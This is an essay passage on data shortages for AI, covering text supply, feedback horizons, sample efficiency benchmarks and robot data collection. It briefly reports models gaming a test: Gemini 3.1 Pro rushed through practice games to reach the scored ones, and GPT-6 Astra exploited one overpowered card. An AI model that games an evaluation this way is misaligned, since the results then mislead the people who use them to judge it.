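Laundry has a clear goal but little data. There are many essays to learn from, but the goal of essay writing is less clear. Two good teachers can give the same essay different grades without either having overlooked anything, since one may care more about originality and the other about structure.

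A task has a clear goal and lacks only data if competent judges would agree on how good an attempt was, given unlimited time and full knowledge of the attempt and its consequences. If they would still disagree, somebody has to decide what the goal is, because more data won't settle it.

Premise 2 therefore applies to fewer tasks than it first appears to. Essay writing has no agreed score, but chatbots learned to write competent essays largely by imitating a huge stock of examples. The disputed goal matters more when a model is meant to surpass good human writers, because there is no agreed score to train it towards that or to show that it has succeeded. Towel folding also falls only partly under the premise. A camera can judge the result, so the shortage is of recorded movements and of a fast, cheap way to make attempts.

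### Why language had a ready supply

Language models had a large supply of training data because people had already written it for their own reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens of accessible, good-quality text. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words. At about three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 1.7 million years to read it all.

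GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of that stock. The largest models now use tens of trillions. Potter also cites Epoch AI's finding that the training sets of language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a developer that now uses 30 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about 20 months. Language could then have its own data bottleneck, where more or better data would improve a model more than extra computing power would.

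Text worked so well partly because there was so much of it, but also because a written document already has the form of what the model has to produce. Every word of a novel is on the page, whereas a video of somebody scrubbing a pan doesn't record how hard the person pressed. Text also needs no labels, because the model learns to predict the next word, which the text already contains, and every word in a passage provides a training example. Robotics has no comparable public stock, as Potter notes, so companies have to make most of their data.

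### What slow feedback costs

When there are too few examples to imitate, a model can learn from its own attempts, but how long each attempt takes to produce a useful result then matters. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced a measure of this called "effective horizon length" in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. It is how much experience a learner needs, on average, to tell whether a small change in its behaviour improved or worsened its performance.

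Cotra estimates the computation needed to train an AI model as roughly F × H × N. F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of samples the model needs, which grows with the model's size. With F and N fixed, a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much computation. Cotra considered horizons from about a second to about 30 years.

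The horizon can be much shorter than the task. Writing a novel takes months, but a model that learns by predicting a novel's next word gets a result after every word. A walking robot that misplaces a foot may fall within a second, even if the walk was meant to last an hour. Chance can also make the horizon longer than the task. A shop that raises a price sees that day's sales in the evening, but it may need weeks to separate the effect of the price from ordinary variation.

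Suppose learning a task takes a billion attempts, split evenly among 10,000 copies of the learner working in parallel. Each copy makes 100,000 attempts in a row, which takes about 28 hours if an attempt lasts one second and about 274 years if it lasts one day.

| Time per attempt | Time needed by 10,000 learners | Learners needed to finish in 28 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 hours | 10,000 |
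| 1 minute | 69 days | 600,000 |
| 1 hour | 11 years | 36 million |
| 1 day | 274 years | 864 million |

Adding learners helps less than one would expect from the last column. If 864 million learners each made about one attempt, nearly all of them would be practising with the same untrained model. A model learns from scores by building later attempts on earlier ones, so some of the waiting has to happen in sequence. Software copies are also cheaper to add than robots, or than shops willing to try out a price.

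The estimate of 274 years depends heavily on the assumption that the learner needs a billion attempts. AlphaGo Zero trained on only 4.9 million games. If each game had taken a whole day, 10,000 copies would have finished in about 16 months, which would be slow and expensive but possible for a determined company. Whether learning from slow attempts is feasible therefore depends on how many the learner needs.

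Developers can also shorten the horizon by giving feedback before a task ends. *EdgeBench* (2026), a test from ByteDance, contains 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering and scientific discovery. An AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, works on each task for at least 12 hours and receives detailed feedback along the way. Agents' learning speed on these tasks doubled about every three months across successive generations of models. This is good evidence that agents can use feedback on long tasks when they get it. But experts had to do substantial work to build the tasks, and that work may be the hardest part of providing similar feedback for running a project or launching a product.

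### How much one score can teach

A long attempt that ends in a single score also provides little information for its length, even if it runs quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

Ord measures information in bits. A learner gains one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so learning the next token in a text provides up to about 16 bits. The figure drops to about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 later in training, when the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

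In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then receive at most one bit of information. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers reasonable for the early reasoning models, that is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than from predicting text. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model used around a million tokens on a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half. On such a task, the model would receive three million times less information per token than from predicting text.

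One bit is also the most information a pass-or-fail score can provide on average. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the score is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts and 0.0015 bits when it succeeds once in 10,000. The average is just as low when the model fails that rarely, so training a fairly reliable system to be very reliable takes many attempts.

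Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that models may fall short of them in either kind of training. Partial credit could also provide more than one bit per attempt. Bits differ in value too, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt succeeded but hardly ever worth knowing the exact wording of a careless comment on a web forum.

AlphaGo Zero suggests a stronger objection. The results of its 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Yet the program became better at Go than any person because it also learned from its own search, which the rules of the game made possible. Ord's limit applies only to the information the learner gets from the score, not to what it can work out from information it already has.

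This objection is much weaker for many practical tasks. No program contains the rules by which customers decide what to buy, so a model has to get that information from outside. If the only feedback it gets is whether each product launch succeeded, Ord's limit is a real constraint. But the model may already know a good deal about customers from reading, and it can also learn much more from a launch, such as from complaints and returned goods, provided that somebody collects this data and the model is able to learn from it.

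Developers can also get more use out of a score by keeping the successful attempts and training the model to imitate them. The score still provides at most one bit about each attempt, but the trained model may quickly find solutions that previously took a long search, and can then use its computing on harder problems.

Ord also looked for the effect in published benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation to answer a question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The thin data are a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers. The falling cost mainly concerns running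 a capable model, and does not settle how much a model can learn from a score.

### Sample efficiency

Both arguments would matter less if models needed fewer attempts or examples. During training, models gain much less skill from each one than people do, so they have lower sample efficiency.

A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day meets about 220 million words in 20 years. GPT-3's training text was about a thousand times as long, and a training set of 30 trillion tokens is about 100,000 times as long. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, which learn chemistry, law and dozens of languages from that text, while the person learns perhaps two languages and can also see and touch things. Even so, people learn to hold a conversation from far less language than these models are trained on.

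Games allow a cleaner comparison. Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through a tower of monsters. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that learned the game from almost no prior knowledge by playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 out of 100 games at a very hard setting. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need more than 4,700 years to play that many. General models have had nowhere near that much practice, and they do much worse. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that they win over 90 percent of games at the easiest setting but at most 20 percent at the hardest.

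Models can also learn without further training. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, but its input includes everything earlier in the session, so it can read a rulebook, try something, see what happens and do better next time. A model that needed trillions of tokens of training may therefore pick up a new task quickly. People also come to a new task with years of experience of other tasks and a brain shaped by evolution. How efficiently a person or a model seems to learn depends on whether one counts this preparation.

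ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, measures this second kind of learning. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people seeing the game for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score on the semi-private games as 0.51 percent in March 2026 and 7.78 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. When Astra could also keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent. In one such run, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

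Some of the earlier weakness came from how people had set the models up. Zeng and colleagues built a system that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent without changing the model's parameters. The model could evidently learn the games from few actions once it had a good method.

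These results show that machines don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new. But they don't show that machines can learn a job this way, because, as ARC Prize notes, the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike open-ended situations in the real world.

### A board game that models could not learn

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests the same ability on a much longer game. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes missions. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it, needs little spatial reasoning, and rewards both planning and good play from turn to turn. One playthrough of the part used in the test takes a person two to four hours and has 21 possible objectives.

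The model gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and plays the game 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of its playthroughs count, so it can use the rest to experiment and take notes. In July 2026, Epoch AI found almost no sign of learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then among the leading models, scored about as well at the end of 30 playthroughs as at the beginning. All three stayed far below an experienced human player, who reached 20 of the 21 objectives.

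GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made fairly basic mistakes in the game. Most damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful cards. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and lasts about 15 rounds in a day. A player choosing at random loses 3.5 and lasts about five. The two models lost 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight, because they often went straight for an objective without first dealing with the animals and obstacles in the way.

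The models also experimented too little. Players build a deck before they start, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 types of deck even by a coarse count, but every model used a single type for at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended several practice playthroughs as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. A guide with advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

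Section 2's loop of guessing, checking and improving can't do much with ten attempts. Even if every score from 0 to 21 were equally likely, ten scores would contain only about 45 bits of information. A person who plays ten times learns mostly from what happens during the games, for example by noticing that a certain animal keeps draining the deck and dealing with it first the next day. The models had access to the same events but failed to turn them into better habits, partly because of their notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes an outside audit, which found that models left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategy.

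In September, GPT-6 Astra reached above-average human performance on EBR-bench. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human participant had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid most of the tactics the test was meant to measure.

A model can score highly without learning from practice, because a stronger model may play better from the start. Epoch AI therefore compares the better of a model's last two playthroughs out of ten with the better of two when it gets only two. Around the time of the July audit, the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from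 practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

The comparison with people is rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 participants, 13 of whom stayed, and measured their learning by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. The participants knew that the first ones didn't count, which may have lowered their early scores and made their improvement look larger. The set-up also affects the models' scores. When a session grows too long, the system replaces the older part with a summary, and changing when this happens raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. That is as much as some models gained from practice, so the change since July is clearer than the exact size of any model's gain.

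### What this does to premise 1

The July results show how much premise 1 depends on the words "in great number". Earthborne Rangers has written rules and a computer scores it exactly, yet the models played it badly and did not improve. A good checker was not enough without either many attempts or the ability to learn from a few. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that focused training would have fixed the problem and that AI companies hadn't tried. That fits the reading of premise 1 as a claim about what happens after a serious effort.

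The autumn results do not contradict the premise, but they make it less useful to the argument. Mass practice is one way for a machine to become skilled, and models are beginning to manage with ten playthroughs where specialised game programs used millions. If that ability carries over to practical work, a shortage of recorded examples or attempts will be a weaker barrier than premise 3 assumes.

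Slow feedback would still be a barrier. In Earthborne Rangers, a player who makes a bad move usually sees cards leave the deck within minutes, and can start again from the same position. If a model managed ten construction projects, it might take years to become clear which of its early decisions were mistakes, and the model could never run the same project twice.

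## Robots and self-driving cars: collecting data that did not exist

Premise 3 is that nobody can cheaply fix the shortage of scores and examples. Robotics is the clearest test of this, because companies have to make most of their own data, and by 2026 they were doing so on a large scale.

### What a robot learns from

A robot training example pairs what the robot sensed at one moment with what it did next. The input is usually a set of camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the towel". Potter describes the usual method as imitation learning, in which the model predicts the robot's next actions, for example as joint angles, instead of Go moves.

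*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an action by two hands with 16 numbers. Each hand takes three numbers for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far it is open. At 30 frames a second, an hour of recording contains 108,000 sets of these numbers. None of them measures grip force, so a model has to infer from the pictures how firmly to hold an object such as an egg.

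Ordinary video shows movement but does not record it as numbers. Methods of collecting robot data differ mainly in how they obtain those numbers and in how closely the recorded movements match what a robot can do.

### Four ways to collect it

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records its camera footage and joint movements. Because the robot itself performs the task, every recorded movement is one it can make. But each hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person for an hour, and operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so they work slowly and clumsily. A manager at a technology company told 第一财经, in *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了* (2026), that an eight-hour shift often yields about one hour of usable data. At that rate, a million usable hours would take 4,000 operators working 250 shifts each.

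The equipment has become much cheaper. A single research arm used to cost about $30,000, roughly the price of a complete mobile kit with four arms today, according to It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*. Plappert (2026), in *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, describes a system with an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and remote controls for under €5,000, excluding tax and computing. A comparable set-up at OpenAI, where Plappert worked on robots, cost about ten times as much in 2019 and 2020. But cheaper arms don't reduce the time operators spend collecting data, and the open datasets remain small. The largest open collection of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours of data, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

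Hand-held grippers let people collect data without a robot. The person does the task directly, holding a tool shaped like the robot's claw with a camera attached. This is faster and more natural than steering a machine, and the tool fits in a bag, so people can record in real kitchens and workshops. However, the recordings cover only what such a claw can do, and the robot's arm may be unable to make a movement that is comfortable for a human arm. The amount of data collected already far exceeds open teleoperation data. The Chinese company Maniformer has collected nearly 150,000 hours with gripper devices and another 350,000 with cameras worn on the hands.

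First-person video needs even less equipment, since workers can wear a camera while they work. In May 2026, the start-up Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free so that it could film the work with cameras on the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#102*, calls such data cheap to collect, varied and true to real physics. The company Lightwheel has released 100,000 hours of it for anyone to use.

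Software then has to estimate the hand positions from the images, and it often fails. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours of video and kept 50,000 after removing stretches where the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or little happened. Human hands also differ from robot grippers. Even so, an hour of video can be more useful than an hour of teleoperation, because a person gets more done with bare hands. The University of Maryland's UMIACS reports that its HumanEgo system succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts on four tasks after learning from 30 minutes of human video per task, and that it outperformed training on teleoperation data collected over the same time by 41 percent.

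Robots that already do paid work can produce data as a by-product. Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one package every seven seconds of data. The data cost little extra, but they only show robots handling parcels. Data from much factory work would be even less useful for training a model, since a welding arm repeats the same movement all day.

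Collecting data from robots at work is also hard to start, which Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, described to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Customers will not pay for a robot that can't do the job, but the robot needs data to learn the job. In Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, says a robot needs to score about 70 out of 100 to start work and can learn the rest on the job. Robotera's first logistics robots took several months to improve this way, and Xi expects later ones to need a few weeks.

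### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi. His *Science Robotics* editorial, "Closing the 100,000 Year 'Data Gap' in Robotics" (2025), compares robot data with the data used to train text and image models.

The calculation converts the training data of such a model into the time a person would need to read or view it all, around 100,000 years. Goldberg takes this conversion from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. At the reading speed used earlier for the stock of text, that is about 17.5 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the largest language models' training sets. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data, which many robots working in parallel had produced in under a year. At one year of data per year, a robot dataset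 as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years to collect.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the gap amounts to 876 million hours. A company with a million hours of data has about 0.1 percent of that. 财新网's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026) reports a similar figure from Tan Ping of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who estimated in November 2026 that useful robots may need a billion hours. Tan also said that some firms claim to have 100,000 hours and a few claim a million. Both estimates assume that robots will need about as much data as language models did, so neither confirms the other.

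Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years also depends on a constant rate of collection, but the rate changed within three months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company had recorded 270,000 hours of manipulation, or about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, reaching 876 million hours would still take almost 1,700 years. But starting from a million hours, it would take about ten years if the total doubled every year, and about three if it grew tenfold every year. The date depends almost entirely on the growth rate, and nobody knows how long fast growth can last.

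Goldberg's editorial compares text and images with hours of data from robots, while most of the large collections of 2026 consist of recordings of people using their own hands.

### An hour of video and an hour of reading

Measuring text and video in hours makes them look more comparable than they are. In an hour, a person reads about 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens. An hour of video has 108,000 frames, each with far more detail than a word, so the video is much larger in raw size. But each frame is nearly identical to the one before, and someone who scrubs pans for an hour makes much the same movement thousands of times. Good writing is far less repetitive, so an hour of text may well contain more new information than an hour of video.

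The amount to be learned also differs, because a robot doesn't need robot data to learn law or foreign languages. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text, images or video, then teach it to move. By the age of 20, a person who is awake 16 hours a day has had only about 117,000 hours of experience, including time spent not handling anything, and can fold a shirt. A million hours is more than eight times that. People learn far more efficiently than current robots, so a million hours may not be enough for a robot, but the human example shows that the task itself doesn't require 876 million.

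Goldberg largely dismissed existing internet videos as a source of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, more than a third of the gap, but recovering exact finger and object movements from flat images is extremely difficult, and Goldberg did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Later evidence suggests that capturing the exact movements matters less than this implies. Of the 50,000 hours that Ma and colleagues used, nearly 41,000 were internet videos in which software had estimated the hand positions imperfectly. Training on these videos still improved robots, as long as the developers then added a small amount of accurate robot data.

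Videos of people working appear to be much more useful for training robots when they come with even rough estimates of hand positions. Ma and colleagues trained one model only to predict how a 1,000-hour set of videos would continue, and it later succeeded in 13 percent of simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds. A second model, which also learned to predict the hand movements in about half of the same footage, succeeded in 34.8 percent.

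### Whether data will be enough

Alongside the editorial, Science Robotics published a debate, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). Goldberg moderated it in May 2025 at a large robotics conference in Atlanta.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises a debate in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data. Rus argued that equations describe controlled settings well but fail outside them, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. Engineers had once programmed recoveries from slips by hand, but as the set of demonstrations grew across several tasks, robots began to recover without being programmed to.

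Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that mathematical models still matter. Billard said that robotics differs from language because real data are scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly, so a system built by adding data alone will be brittle. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg favoured combining data with models, and gave examples of robots trained only on data that struggled with unusual cases a physical model could have predicted.

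Goldberg accepts in the editorial that learning from data will eventually win and disputes only the timing. Until then, Goldberg recommends combining learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one at a time. This is meant to make robots reliable enough to earn money, after which their work supplies the data. Goldberg has a stake in this advice, since it describes how Ambi operates, but Ambi's 22 years of data are also good evidence that it can work.

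Results since the debate mostly favour Rus and Tedrake on how much robots can learn from data. Those results do less to answer Kaelbling's worry about rare failures where failure is dangerous, because folding 99 shirts out of 100 doesn't show that a robot is reliable enough for such settings.

### The rush to collect

Most of the large collection efforts reported in 2026 are in China, where investors put 93.5 billion yuan into robotics companies of this kind in the first half of the year, several times as much as a year earlier. In September, Maniformer announced that it had made 20,000 sets of recording equipment and collected more than a million hours of data, none of it from robots. The retailer JD has started a programme in the city of Suqian, where people wear cameras on their heads at home and at work, and aims to collect more than 10 million hours within two years. Ten million hours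 would be about 1.1 percent of Goldberg's gap. In the United States, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video and is also aiming for 10 million.

Other projects have failed. A data centre in Beijing's Shougang Park opened in March 2025 with a hundred robots and ten mock workplaces, including a car assembly line and a shop, and planned to trade more than a million records a year. By September 2026 it had stopped operating, and its technology partner had withdrawn. The operator said it was converting the site to a different technology. If each of a hundred robots produced one usable hour of data per shift, they would yield only about 25,000 hours in a working year, but wages, electricity and rent would be the same as if each produced a full eight hours per shift.

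Yicai Global found that robot makers also consider the quality of the data they can buy inconsistent, and that several have set up their own collection operations as a result. Zhang Yufeng, head of Unbounded Dynamics, said that purpose-built facilities lack the atmosphere and complexity of real factories and shops. The manager who described the eight-hour shifts said that in a real room the sunlight moves and people walk past, and that a model trained without these changes performs badly when they occur. Mock workplaces are still expanding in some places, though. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which has more than 150 robots, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers and wants to build a dataset of a million hours.

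Yao Maoqing, chairman of the supplier Maniformer, told 第一财经 that the data bottleneck had eased, but added that robots will eventually need tens or hundreds of millions of hours. Generalist went further in November 2025, writing that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Both companies have an interest in saying so. By April 2026 Generalist had nearly doubled its dataset to half a million hours and credited part of its progress to the extra data, which suggests it still found more data worth paying for.

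In one of Generalist's experiments, models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued on the company's large dataset, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. The bottleneck for the small models was their size, not the amount of data. A developer with a lot of data therefore also needs a large model to make use of it, and a large model costs more to train and has to run fast enough to control a moving arm.

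### Whether more data makes better robots

Several groups have tested how the amount of first-person video used in training affects a robot's performance. They train versions of a model on different amounts, give each version the same practice on a real or simulated robot, and compare the results.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, did this with five tasks that need skilful fingers, including separating one playing card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The robot's average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean 71 percent of attempts succeeded. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a smaller but tightly controlled test of the same kind. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives Dyna's figures for its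 DYNA-2 model, which cover the widest range.

| Source | Hours of video | Held fixed | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Robot demonstrations for each task | Completion score, five real tasks | 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 50,000 | Model design, 50 robot demonstrations per task | Success on 50 simulated tasks with randomised surroundings | 21.5% to 42.9% |
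| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 45,900 | 14,600 hours of robot data | Success on 20 real tasks, without practice on them | 20.0% to 30.5% |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0 to 7,831 | Model, robot data, number of training steps | Success on four real tasks | Higher at every increase |
| Topic Queue on DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million | Practice on robots afterwards | Score on 14 tasks | 20% to 53% |

More video helped in every case. Ma and colleagues used bigger training batches for their bigger datasets, so part of their gain could have come from the extra training. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* kept the number of training steps the same by repeating the smaller datasets, and performance still rose modestly with more data, so extra training does not explain its gain. However, it made only 20 attempts per task, and chance alone can easily shift a success rate by ten percentage points in so few attempts.

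Video of people can also replace some robot demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. Ma and colleagues found that, against unfamiliar backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better with five robot demonstrations per task than a model trained without the video did with 50. *HumanScale* (2026) compared equal hours of first-person video and robot data. Training on the video gave more accurate predictions of a robot's movements, especially on new tasks. That experiment measured errors on recordings, and a model that predicts recorded movements well can still drop things when it controls a robot.

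Some robot data still seem necessary. In *Motus2* (2026), human video raised average success on five delicate tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb, from 0 to 51 percent, and further training on robot data raised it to 84 percent. Zheng and colleagues needed little robot data. They added a training stage with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings in matching scenes. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88 percent of the time. Without either the large video collection or the matching stage, it failed.

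### How far the trend can go

Performance rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in data, so each further gain of the same size needs ten times as much data as the last. Dyna's score rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 99 percent would take some 15 billion hours of data, about 17 times Goldberg's gap.

The formula that Zheng and colleagues fitted can't hold indefinitely either. It gives the error in predicting human hand movements as L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D. They define D as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares, so D must stand for thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and would reach zero at about three million. Two people never fold a shirt in quite the same way, so no model can predict the movements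 perfectly, and the curve has to flatten before it reaches zero. JD's 10 million hours may therefore reduce the error less than the trend so far suggests.

Averages can also hide sudden changes. Dyna Robotics states that performance improves "smoothly and predictably", but its model never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, and succeeded in 90 percent of attempts when trained on a million. Extrapolating from the first three results would have suggested that it would always fail. The average trend is therefore a fairly poor guide for a company deciding whether to pay for more data to improve a particular task.

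The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Ma and colleagues built two series of datasets that ended in the same 5,000-hour collection. In the first, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 kinds of task. In the second, the 100-hour set covered only 62, and variety grew with size. Performance rose more steeply in the second series. Since both series end with the same data, this means the narrow 100 hours produced worse performance than the varied 100 hours. Based on the fitted lines, the gap was roughly eight percentage points on tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds. A million hours from a few factories could therefore be less useful than a much smaller collection from many homes, which supports the robot makers' complaints about mock workplaces.

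How developers process the recordings matters about as much. When Ma and colleagues converted hand positions from four sources to one consistent set of coordinates, the success rate with unfamiliar backgrounds rose from 43.2 to 52.2 percent without any new videos. The number of hours recorded doesn't reflect this kind of improvement, which costs far less than filming.

### What robots can do

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most factory robots because those follow fixed scripts.

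| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; inspecting things under water |
| Pilot projects | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
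| Early research | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots did well where someone could arrange the surroundings to suit them, as in a warehouse, or where small errors did no harm. Their success had little to do with how difficult a person would find the work. Amazon's Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for help with the ones it can't handle, but no robot had taken a rubbish bag out of its bin and tied it shut. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. This was a smaller problem than one might expect, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner from doing it.

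Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, rooms and tasks without much retraining. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions, as robots handled unfamiliar clothes in unfamiliar homes.

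Progress since then has been quick on tasks that a robot can practise. In April 2026, Generalist reported success rates of 99 percent at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, with about one hour of robot data for each. Its previous model averaged 64 percent on the same three tasks, and a model trained without the company's large video-style collection averaged 19 percent. The company says that not every task it tried reached 99 percent. The improvement isn't due to data alone, because the company also changed its training methods. Laundry robots from Gobano and Sunday have since begun folding clothes outside the laboratory.

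Robots do much worse on tasks they haven't practised. In the last experiment by Ma and colleagues, a November 2026 model trained on over 60,000 hours of data had a success rate of 30.5 percent on 20 real tasks it had no specific training for. After practice, a related model succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts at four tasks under changed lighting and with a different tablecloth. Without the human video, it succeeded in only 2.5 percent of attempts under the same changes.

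For premise 3, the important change is the cost of each additional task. If a company can teach a robot to fold boxes with one hour of robot data, the shortage for box folding is no longer expensive to fix. The half a million hours of data that made this possible were expensive, but the company pays for them once and can use them for every later task. This makes the premise much weaker for simple handling work than it was in 2025. It remains plausible for cooking or assembling furniture, where a robot has to complete many steps in sequence and nobody has shown that an hour of data is nearly enough.

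### Driving

Companies have gone further in gathering their own data for driving than for any other practical task, and the car itself made this easier. A car with a person at the wheel already resembles a teleoperated robot. A computer can record the cameras, steering and brakes during trips the driver would make anyway, so collecting the data takes no extra operator time. The movements are also simpler. A driver mainly controls direction and speed, while the robot hands that Zheng and colleagues used have 22 movable joints each.

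Navigation also requires less precision. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation involves no delicate contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably. They call autonomous navigation the most mature ability they examined and describe self-driving cars as already in widespread use, though within set areas and sometimes under human monitoring.

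Goldberg presents Waymo, which runs robot taxis in several American cities, as the leading example of a company whose product collects its data. Waymo uses recordings of the taxis' trips to improve their driving, which lets it add related skills such as merging onto a highway. Goldberg writes that Waymo also combines learned models with conventional engineering, and that human operators remotely guide a taxi when it meets something unfamiliar.

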